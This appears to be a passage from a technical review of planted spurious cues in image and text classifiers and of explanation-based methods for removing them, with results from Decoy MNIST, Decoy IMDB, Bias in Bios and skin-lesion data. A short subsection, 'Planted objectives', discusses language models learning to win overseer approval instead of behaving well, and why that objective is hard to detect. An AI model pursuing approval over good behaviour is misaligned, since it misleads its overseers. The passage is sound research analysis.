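The main score for plausibility was Importance Mass, the share of a map's total weight that falls on the clothing. Invariance and Alignment raised it by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency had a smaller effect. As in the 2023 study of Decoy MNIST, the improvement carried over best to related methods. It was clear for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients but weaker for LIME, SHAP (another method that hides parts of the image) and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time.

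To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues deleted pixels in steps of 5%, once starting with those a map ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. For LIME and SHAP, they deleted whole segments instead. After each step $i$, they recorded how often the network still predicted the same class, which gives $M_i$ for the first order and $L_i$ for the second. The score, called DDS, is:

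$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Bigl(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Bigr)^3$$

A correct ranking scores high because deleting the top-ranked pixels changes the prediction early, while deleting the bottom-ranked ones changes it late. The weights $w_i$ make the early steps count most. With 20 steps, the tenth step has 17% of the weight of the first.

DDS did not track accuracy or plausibility. Invariance and Alignment sometimes raised DDS for gradient maps. Sufficiency often lowered it for ResNet18, and with strong background cues it lowered DDS for all six explanation methods, even though accuracy and foreground preference had improved.

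The same thing happened with the combined objective and the strongest square. Accuracy rose, the network relied more on the clothing, and the maps moved onto the clothing, but DDS fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training changed the maps more than it changed the network's behaviour, so the new maps hide some remaining sensitivity to the square.

That may be right, but a simpler explanation is possible. An uncorrected network that relies on one small square is easy to explain because deleting the square is enough to change its prediction. Once the network uses the whole garment, it is harder to explain because its evidence is spread over many pixels, so no ranking of them will produce such a sudden change. DDS could therefore fall even if the maps reflected the network no less accurately than before. This wouldn't account for the result with backgrounds, where the original cue was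 already spread out.

A map that correctly shows a network's reliance on the square gets a high DDS, so a high DDS does not mean the network is good.

Dembinsky and colleagues caution that their images are synthetic and that the trade-offs may differ for natural confounders. They used only input gradients to guide training, and another explanation method might work better. They also chose the four strengths in the combined objective separately, which may understate how well that objective can perform. They still think that penalties on explanation maps can work when the mask reflects the real causes of the label. They propose training networks towards deliberately implausible masks to find out how much explanation maps can change while behaviour stays the same.

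### Whether a cue's influence survives its removal

Much of the evidence that a network has changed comes from removing or changing the cue and measuring the effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, remove the cue from the middle of the network's computation rather than from the image, so their claim that image classifiers keep using visual cues after removal may not challenge this evidence.

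They run a classifier on an image $x$ and on a copy $x^{\setminus q}$ without the cue $q$. At a chosen layer, they take the internal activations at the cue's location in the first run and replace them with those from the second. The rest of the network then continues from the mixture. If $z_c$ is the score of the class predicted for the original image, and $z_{l,c}^{\mathrm{wd}}$ is its score after a replacement at layer $l$, they define withdrawability as:

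$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}^{\mathrm{wd}}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 3 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 3.5, $W_l$ is $4.5/5 = 0.9$, so the replacement has undone most of the cue's effect. If a replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.5, $W_l$ is $0.5/5 = 0.1$.

Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, which pairs types of bird with land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars, which pairs types of car with backgrounds and accompanying objects. In 86% to 93% of cases, withdrawability fell to a low value, typically about 60% of the way through the network, and stayed there. They call this evidence lock-in. By that point, information from the cue has spread to other locations, so replacing the activations at the cue's original location no longer removes it. This is unsurprising, since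 the layers of these networks combine information from different parts of the image.

The finding doesn't weaken tests that change the image itself. As their baseline for a prediction free of the cue, Wang and Lu themselves run the model separately on an image without it. An ordinary classifier keeps nothing from one image to the next, so the cue can affect that run only through what the network has learned about images that lack it. The random shades test in Decoy MNIST and the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues both use images in which the cue has been changed before the network runs.

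Lock-in is a bigger problem for methods that look for the cue late in the network. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, and a Grad-CAM penalty suppresses activity there at the cue's location. If the information has already moved elsewhere, the heat map could show nothing at that location while the cue still affects the prediction. Wang and Lu didn't test Grad-CAM, but their results are a reason to test whether this happens.

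Wang and Lu also report a baseline that removes the cue from the input. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 75.8% to 85.7%, while their own method, which repairs the activations before lock-in, reached 93.8%. They also measured how far each prediction remained from the cue-free one, with 0 meaning no difference. Removing the cue from the input left a difference of 0.36, and they infer that this is not equivalent to resetting the cue's influence inside the network.

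But if the edited image were the same as the reference image, the difference would be exactly 0. By the same definition, the uncorrected network should score 1, yet it scored 0.89. The comparison must therefore involve some other difference between images or models, so the 0.36 isn't evidence that a cue still has an effect after it is removed.

The way a cue is removed may affect the result. An edit can leave traces or make an image look unfamiliar, and either can change a prediction. Removing part of an image can even add information. When Dembinsky and colleagues hid the clothing for their Uncertainty objective, they covered it with a disc, because a boot-shaped hole would have revealed that the missing item was a boot.

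## Planted cues in text classifiers and language models

In text, a cue can be a word, a pair of words or the word order. A program can delete or swap a word without leaving the outline that an edited photograph might, and the rationale mask is just a list of word positions. But a word inserted at random usually breaks the grammar, which can make the cue noticeable. Researchers can avoid this by using words already in the text, though the cue may then be rare, like the "movie" decoy.

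### Three word decoys in film reviews

In 2020, Rieger and colleagues planted three cues in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection of film-review sentences that later supplied the "movie" decoy. For the first, they inserted "text" at a random place in each positive sentence and "video" in each negative one. For the second, they used one of the articles "the" and "a" only in positive sentences and the other only in negative ones. For the third, they marked positive sentences with "she" and negative ones with "he". The last two cues leave the grammar mostly intact but sometimes introduce factual errors, as in a positive sentence that refers to Al Pacino as "she".

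The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The team corrected it with CDEP, which penalised any contribution from the cue words. The table shows percentage accuracy on test sentences without the planted bias.

| Cue | No correction | CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 56.6 | 75.4 |
| "the" and "a" | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| "he" and "she" | 64.2 | 78.0 |

The pronouns appear in about 2% of the training sentences, so the last row covers only test sentences that contain one. Accuracy on the other sentences didn't change.

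CDEP partly corrected the model for all three cues. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), an LSTM scored 87.8% on the same collection without decoys. If that score is taken as full recovery, CDEP recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the inserted words and 35% of that lost to the articles. These shares are approximate because the two LSTMs differ.

Overlap between the cue and the object limited CDEP on ColorMNIST, but it can't explain the difficulty here, because a program could identify exactly which words were cues. CDEP was the only correction in the comparison, so it is unclear whether the difficulty comes from the method or from text.

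### Decoy IMDB

For Decoy IMDB, Ghitu and colleagues used whole reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. They put the word "spielberg" in front of every positive training review and "jonah" in front of every negative one. Each test review got one of the two words at random, in a random position. The decoy exaggerates a natural confounder, since Wang and Culotta had already found that the director's name is associated with positive reviews.

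The classifier was BERT with a small output network on top. A word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can, so the text version of RRR penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of the masked words. An embedding is the vector of 768 numbers that BERT uses to represent a word.

R4, which searches for the largest gradient near each training example, alters the cue by swapping whole words. Rand-R4 replaces masked words with random choices from a list of known spurious words, repeats this several times and penalises the largest gradients. Adv-R4 replaces each masked word, in order, with the word that makes the gradient largest. The table shows accuracy in percent.

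| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| RRR | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| RRR with smoothed gradients | 74.0 | 68.6 |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2 | 74.0 |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 | 83.0 |

The scores without correction match those expected from a classifier that uses only the planted word. The word is misleading in about half of the test reviews, so such a classifier would be right about half the time overall and almost never on the misleading reviews. The uncorrected models therefore relied almost entirely on the word, even when it was moved from the front of the review to a random position.

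Adv-R4 did best, but it probably didn't undo all the damage, since the BERT model of Bastings and colleagues scored 93.5% on unaltered IMDB reviews. The worst-group scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 points for Adv-R4, 20 for RRR and 25 for RRR with smoothed gradients. A single unusual run could easily reverse the order of the middle rows.

### Which attribution methods find the words

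In both of these experiments, one word was enough to reveal the label. Natural cues can be more complicated. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the text of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means nothing without the words around it, and the order matters too. They therefore planted three types of cue, made from invented tokens that appear nowhere else in the data:

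- **Single token:** marker 0 or marker 1 gives the label.
- **Token in context:** a marker gives the label only if a certain third token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To plant a cue, the researchers copied a sample of texts, enlarging each dataset by 20%, then inserted the tokens at random positions in the copies and set the labels to match the cue, whatever the text said. A glowing review could therefore carry a negative label, unlike in most decoy datasets, where the labels stay correct. This makes it clearer which tokens an explanation should highlight, because the planted tokens are the only useful evidence in the copies. For two-token cues, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens alone into some of the ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model couldn't reliably predict the label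 from a single token.

They trained an LSTM and BERT on three datasets: film-review sentences of about 20 words, IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. On test sets where every text contained the cue, the models scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data, without the cues, scored 50% on the same test sets, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. On ordinary test data, the planted cues lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, too little to notice.

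#### Scores for the short sentences

The main score is the share of the cue's $k$ tokens that a method ranks among its top $k$, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

For an ordered pair, $k$ is 2. A method that ranks marker 0 first and "boring" second scores 0.5 for that sentence. The table gives the scores for the film-review sentences.

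| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The ranking of explanation methods nearly reverses between the two models. Gradient length does worst on the LSTM and best on BERT, while gradient times input does well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged.

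The type of cue also matters. All four methods found the single token in the LSTM almost every time, so a test with that cue alone would have suggested that the choice of method hardly matters. On IMDB reviews, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context. The methods mostly did worse on longer texts.

These scores come from one training run per model. That is enough to establish large gaps, such as 0.99 against 0.29, but not small ones.

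#### The same gradient, summarised differently

A word's gradient has as many entries as its embedding, and an explanation method has to reduce them to one score. The same gradient can make a word look crucial or irrelevant, depending on the method and the embedding. Suppose an embedding has only two entries and the gradient is $(3, -3)$. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, but the average of its entries is 0 because they cancel. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient and the embedding entry by entry and adds up the results, so it gives 6 if the embedding is $(1, -1)$ and 0 if it is $(1, 1)$.

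On BERT, using the average instead of the length cut the score for the single token from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged, found single-token cues in the same dataset only 12–13% of the time. It may not fully explain that result, since 0.4 is still about three times as high as 12–13%.

Other settings had similar effects. For the ordered pair on BERT, Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with the padding token. LIME improved when it used 1,000 altered copies of each text instead of 100, especially for long texts. A poor result for Integrated Gradients may therefore be due to the choice of baseline.

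#### Whether the models used both tokens

The near-perfect test scores show that the models used the planted tokens, but not that they used both tokens in a pair. Every test text with a marker also contained the context token, so a model that ignored the context token would have done just as well. An explanation that scored 0.5 would then be correct rather than a failure. The ordinary training texts with a lone token discouraged models from relying on the marker alone, but only a test on similar texts could rule this out. Integrated Gradients and LIME mostly found both tokens when applied to the same LSTM, which suggests that it used both, but these methods were themselves being tested.

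Even from a perfect score, a reader learns only which words matter. With the ordered pair, both markers appear in every affected text of both classes, so a map that highlights both doesn't show that whichever comes first decides the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores don't reveal a model's logic or the interactions between words.

### Removing a cue from inside a language model

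Some cues in text, such as gender, have no fixed list of words. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used gender as the cue in Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. As with the "movie" decoy, they created the cue by leaving examples out, and every biography is genuine. A balanced test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

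Pronouns reveal gender, but so can first names and other details, so a mask over the words would probably miss something. The team looked for the cue in the model's internal activations instead. Individual neurons rarely correspond to one recognisable concept, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

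Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ and a strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is zero for most features on any given text. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce, which accounts for between 1% and 15% of the variance here.

Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's accuracy on the training data depends on each feature, and keep the features with large effects.
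2. Have a person read the texts that activate each of these features most strongly and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

The classifier was a linear model on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The first step left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women. The table shows results on the balanced set, in percent. The gender column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal.

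| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck is a rival method in which the classifier sees only how strongly a text relates to each concept on a list.

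The first two columns reveal how the classifier handled conflicts between gender and profession. Let $a$ be its accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and $b$ its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The profession score is $P = (a+b)/2$. For people who break the pattern, a wrong profession is a match with gender, so the gender score is $G = (a + 1 - b)/2$. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives:

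$$a = P + G - 0.5, \qquad b = P - G + 0.5$$

Without correction, $a$ is 99% and $b$ is about 25%, so the classifier followed gender in three quarters of the conflicts. After SHIFT, the two accuracies are about 93% and 85%, and after retraining, they are 95% and 91%. These steps remove most of gender's influence, leaving a small effect.

Even the slight fall in the gender score after retraining is useful evidence, because gender still predicted the profession perfectly in the training data. If the remaining features had carried a strong trace of gender, the classifier could easily have relearned the cue.

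Marks and colleagues also compared the human judgements with an automatic method, which used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 features that contributed most to the gender score. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but the worst group scored only 62.9%, so the human choices did at least as well without any labelled data from the balanced set. People couldn't choose which neurons to remove in the same way, because almost none of the neurons made sense to a reader. Using the balanced data to choose 55 neurons and removing them raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%.

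The researchers describe SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what the signals are. The experiment is weaker evidence for that claim because they had planted the cue themselves and knew about gender when they judged the features. Gender is also an easy concept to recognise. A harder test would give the 67 features to people who did not know what was wrong with the classifier, as in the user studies of attribution maps.

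The outcome also depends on the autoencoder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and reported a further gain of 1.7% in profession accuracy.

### The same cue in larger models

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran the biography test on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which finds important features by fitting a sparse regression from the features to the label:

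$$\hat A = \arg\min_{A}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(y, A^\top Z\bigr) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Here $Z$ contains the feature strengths at one layer, $y$ the labels and $\mathcal{L}$ the prediction loss. The penalty $\lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$ sets most coefficients to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest coefficients and removes those related to gender, as in SHIFT. The table gives profession accuracy and worst-group accuracy, in percent.

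| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

On Pythia-70M, removing the features produced most of the improvement, and retraining added a little. On Gemma-2-2B, removing them brought the gender score down to 51.6%, close to the ideal, but profession accuracy rose by only about 3 points. Retraining the linear classifier then added 21 points. The remaining features must therefore have contained enough information about the profession, but the old classifier wasn't using it well. Retraining, the optional fourth step, may be essential in larger models.

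SHIFT's advantage over the concept bottleneck also shrank. With retraining, SHIFT led on the worst group by 21 points for Pythia-70M and 6 for Gemma-2-2B, but trailed by 1 for Gemma-2-9B. If a list of ready-made concepts does as well, this decoy no longer shows that sparse autoencoders are needed. The decoy may be too easy for models of this size, because gender is an obvious concept to put on the list.

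CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find the features in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 seconds for SHIFT, excluding the time a person needs to read them. Yin and colleagues mainly claim that CircuitLasso is faster, not that it is more accurate. SHIFT estimates the effect of removing each feature, whereas CircuitLasso uses only correlations between features and labels. Correlations were apparently good enough for a cue that predicts the label perfectly, but the two methods might perform differently on a weaker cue.

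### Using a planted cue to grade autoencoders

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a scored version of this kind of experiment, called spurious correlation removal. The test starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading attribute along with the intended one, switches off the $N$ top-ranked autoencoder features, and measures how much of the misleading correlation disappears. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a high score means the autoencoder has concentrated the attribute in a few removable features. The test uses two datasets and values of $N$ from 2 to 500, with 10 as the standard.

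The test doesn't retrain the classifier after removing the features, and the Gemma-2-2B results suggest this is a problem. There, the influence of gender had almost disappeared, but accuracy stayed low until the team retrained the classifier. A low removal score could therefore mean that the autoencoder failed to isolate the cue, or that it isolated the cue but the classifier needed retraining to work well without it. Reporting the score with and without retraining would help to distinguish between these explanations.

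An autoencoder can also get better at representing concepts while getting worse at letting someone remove a cue. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a short round of extra training that substantially improved some autoencoders on two other SAEBench tests. One measures whether single features match known concepts, and the other whether changing one attribute leaves related ones alone. The same training notably lowered the removal score.

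### Planted objectives

Marks and colleagues' larger concern was language models that people reward during training. "The overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may predict the reward equally well, just as gender and profession both predicted the label in the biographies. In that case, training does not favour learning one over the other.

Researchers could deliberately train a model to seek approval, but that flaw would be a planted objective rather than a planted cue. A cue is part of the input, so researchers can mark, delete or randomise it. An objective is a result that the model's outputs tend to bring about across many inputs. No particular word in a prompt corresponds to it, so researchers have no mask to compare with an attribution map.

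Verifying that a model has adopted an objective is also harder. A set of biographies of male nurses and female professors was enough to test for reliance on gender. To test for an objective, researchers would have to construct, for each kind of task, new situations in which winning approval and behaving well require different outputs. A model might also seek approval only in some situations, so finding no approval-seeking in one set of tests wouldn't rule the objective out.

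SHIFT could in principle still work, because it starts from the model's internal features rather than the words of a prompt. The autoencoder would need to have a feature for approval, and a person would need to recognise that feature as a problem. The gender experiment provides little evidence about whether a person would recognise it, since a feature that responds to pleasing the reader could look appropriate in an assistant.

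## Comparison with confounders that nobody planted

Corrections that work on decoys are useful only if they also work on misleading cues that nobody planted. The main test case is a set of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which networks learn to classify as benign or malignant. Coloured patches, such as plasters, lie next to the lesion in about half the benign images and in none of the malignant ones.

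### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Rieger and colleagues used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. To make the masks, they had a program divide each photograph into areas of similar colour and mark those that differed strongly from light skin. They then retrained the last layers of a network already trained to recognise everyday objects.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the averages over three runs, on test images without patches:

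| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 |
| No penalty, patch images left out | 0.88 |
| RRR | 0.75 |
| CDEP | 0.89 |

RRR had scored 99.0% on the same team's Decoy MNIST, slightly more than CDEP, but here it did much worse than using no correction. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients stops a network from learning relevant features. They note in a footnote, though, that RRR needed so much memory that they could train on only 16 images at a time, with a very low learning rate, and couldn't search widely for better settings. Friedrich and colleagues later trained the same type of network on skin images, also 16 at a time, and RRR lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. RRR's poor result in 2020 therefore probably had more to do with the settings than with the penalty.

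CDEP's gain is small, at 0.02, and leaving out the images with patches achieves half of it. Anyone who can mark the patches can also find the images that contain them. About 9,700 benign images have patches, but without them the benign images still outnumber the malignant ones by four to one.

The gain was small partly because the network still had to learn the real task despite the patches. In Decoy MNIST, the square gives away the label of every training image. A patch is just as reliable when it appears, but only about 45% of the images have one. To classify the rest, the network has to tell benign lesions from malignant ones.

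The other reason is that AUC on patch-free images can't show most of the harm. If a network lowers its cancer score by a fixed amount whenever an image contains a patch, the ranking of patch-free images stays the same, however large that amount is. The AUC would fall only if the patches had also kept the network from learning about lesions. A network with an AUC of 0.87 could therefore still rely heavily on patches.

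The network trained without patch images had an AUC of 0.93 on the full test set. If half the benign test images had patches, its AUC on those must have been about $2 \times 0.93 - 0.88 = 0.98$. It can't have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, so the patched images must be easier for some other reason. Heo and colleagues observe that these images show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale, which masking the patch doesn't change.

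### False alarms and missed cancers

Heo and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch on the same images and reported accuracy separately for each group. The last column is the average of the two groups without patches, calculated from their figures. All numbers are percentages.

| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96.5 | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
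| RRR | 99.0 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 98.9 | 72.1 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 99.0 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Guaranteed range | 98.5 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Search and RRR | 98.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

The uncorrected network correctly classified nearly all benign lesions that had a patch, but little more than half of those without one. It apparently treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Every correction in the table reduced these false alarms but also made the network miss more cancers. With RRR, the share of missed cancers rose from 20% to 37%.

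This is roughly what one would expect if the network stopped treating a missing patch as evidence of cancer. That change makes the network less biased but not much better at classifying lesions. The last column barely changes, and only the combination of search and RRR improved it by more than a point. Raising the uncorrected network's threshold for calling a lesion malignant would make a similar trade without any masks.

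Heo and colleagues' main measure is accuracy on the worst group, which rose from 55.9% to 67.5% with the combined method. This measure can rise when errors are split more evenly between false alarms and missed cancers, so much of the increase could come from having fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. A doctor might well prefer the uncorrected network's errors, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed cancer.

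The corrected networks may also still have used the patches. When the team painted over the patches with the image's average colour, accuracy on these benign images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the search method and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the guaranteed range. Some of the drop may have occurred because painted-over patches can look unnatural. The results also varied by about 17 points between runs, and the paper gives no figure for the uncorrected network. Still, a method that improved the worst group by more than eight points seems to have left the network relying on the patches a good deal.

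### A second confounder turns up

When testing on ISIC19, Friedrich and colleagues removed images with patches from the test set to make it less confounded. The uncorrected network scored 88.4%, and none of the six correction methods scored higher. Five scored between 87.5% and 88.4%. The influence-function penalty, which had done best on Decoy MNIST, scored 80.3%. If the classes were as unequal as in Rieger and colleagues' data, a network that classified every patch-free image as benign would score about 81%.

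RRR also changed the explanation maps less on ISIC19 than on the decoys. The share of the patch that input gradients highlighted fell from 33.2% to 16.6%, whereas on the decoys they had stopped highlighting the cue altogether. The paper reports lower scores for all methods, but CAIPI's score for Grad-CAM and CDEP's for LIME went up.

Friedrich and colleagues caution that the patches are only the confounder they know about, and that others may remain. They say this because they noticed weight on the dark corners of a photograph in a Grad-CAM map of the network corrected with RRR. The corners could be another misleading cue, one that nobody had planted. They count noticing such cues as a benefit of working with explanations, but they didn't test whether the network's predictions depended on the corners.

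The discovery also undermines the accuracy figures. If the corners predict the diagnosis in both the training and test images, a network can switch from patches to corners without losing accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues used only the decoy datasets for their remaining tests, which covered faulty masks, scarce masks and already misled networks.

### Diseased leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues studied a confounder that arose in the laboratory. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some discs were healthy and others were infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths besides visible light, was 99% accurate. The team found this suspicious because only about half the infected samples had visible spots.

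Grouping the network's Grad-CAM maps by similarity showed that they highlighted the tissue for healthy leaves but the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements then confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. The measurements are better evidence than the maps alone because they establish that the agar contained a usable signal.

A plant biologist decided that using the background was always wrong. The team turned this rule into a mask for every image and simulated the rest of the interaction. Training with a Grad-CAM version of RRR moved the maps onto the leaf, often onto the spots.

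They had no test images without the confounder, so they replaced the background with a uniform fill. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the two classes.

| Background of the test images | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99 | 95 |
| Average of the background | 81 | 87 |
| Average of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

The corrected network did better with both fills, so the correction clearly changed its behaviour. It is much less clear how heavily the first network depended on the agar. Its accuracy fell by 18 points with one fill and by 49 points, to chance, with the other. Neither fill looks like real agar, and these figures don't show how much of each drop comes from the lost cue and how much from the strange background.

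The correction was less successful with ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the maps still showed weight on the background whatever settings the team tried. They attribute this to colour photographs offering no alternative to the background. The hyperspectral network could switch to non-visible wavelengths that reveal infected tissue, which colour photographs don't contain. On Decoy MNIST, a better reason is always available because the digit is easy to read.

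Whether the agar is a wrong reason is also debatable. If the infection changes the agar, then the agar is real evidence of disease in this laboratory, though it is useless in a field, where there is no agar. The biologist's mask therefore reflects a decision about where people will use the network, which the data alone couldn't have settled.

Heo and colleagues used the same plants and replaced the background with the average colour of the training images. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% without correction, 68.2% with RRR and 76.7% with search and RRR combined. When they added noise to the background instead, the order stayed the same, but the combined method's lead over RRR was about one point with weak noise and 16 points with the strongest.

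### Salient ImageNet

In Salient ImageNet, people have marked the core and spurious regions of everyday photographs. Heo and colleagues used six of its classes, including gorillas and dragonflies, and a pretrained network. They measured relative core sensitivity (RCS):

$$\mathrm{RCS} = 100 \times \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

Here $a_C$ is the accuracy when noise covers everything outside the core region, $a_S$ is the accuracy when it covers everything outside the spurious region, and $\bar a$ is their average. If a network scores 90% in the first case and 70% in the second, its RCS is $100 \times 0.2/0.4 = 50$, out of a maximum of 100.

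RRR raised RCS from 47.9 to 52.5 but lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Search and RRR together reached an RCS of 65.0 with an accuracy of 94.6%. Ghitu and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025, when RRR raised RCS from 48.5 to 51.6 but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while Adv-R4 reached an RCS of 68.5 with no loss of accuracy.

The measure favors Search and R4, which both train on images with altered pixels in the spurious region, so noise there differs less from their training data. The test set also seems to have had only 112 images, since all the accuracies that Ghitu and colleagues report are multiples of 1/112. RRR's loss of 3.6 points would then be a difference of four photographs.

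The uncorrected network got 99.1% of the photographs right, which would mean it made one error. A correction could therefore barely improve ordinary accuracy, and the noise test is the only evidence for making one.

### Whether the rankings agree

Two papers ran enough methods on both kinds of data to compare the rankings. The tables rank seven corrections by accuracy on the worst group, with 1 as the best. The ranks for Heo and colleagues, whose decoy covers half the image, are:

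| Method | Decoy MNIST | ISIC | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and RRR | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Guaranteed range and RRR | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Search for the worst change | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Guaranteed range | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| RRR | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Random changes | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| CDEP | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Ghitu and colleagues used a small corner patch, on digits and on skin images:

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plants |
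|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cert-R4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adv-R4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Rand-R4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Guaranteed range and RRR | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RRR | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| RRR with smoothed gradients | 6 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Guaranteed range | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, it is:

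$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In Heo and colleagues' results, Decoy MNIST has a correlation of 0.89 with each natural dataset. In Ghitu and colleagues' results, its correlation is 0.50 with ISIC and 0.71 with the plant dataset.

The correlation between the two natural datasets, ISIC and the plants, is 0.79 in the first study and 0.50 in the second. Decoy MNIST therefore predicted the ranking on a natural dataset at least as well as the other natural dataset did.

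Decoy DERM predicted the results on ISIC less well (0.14), although both consist of skin images. This probably means little, because six of the seven methods were within 3.4 points of each other on Decoy DERM, and small random differences in training could have changed their order.

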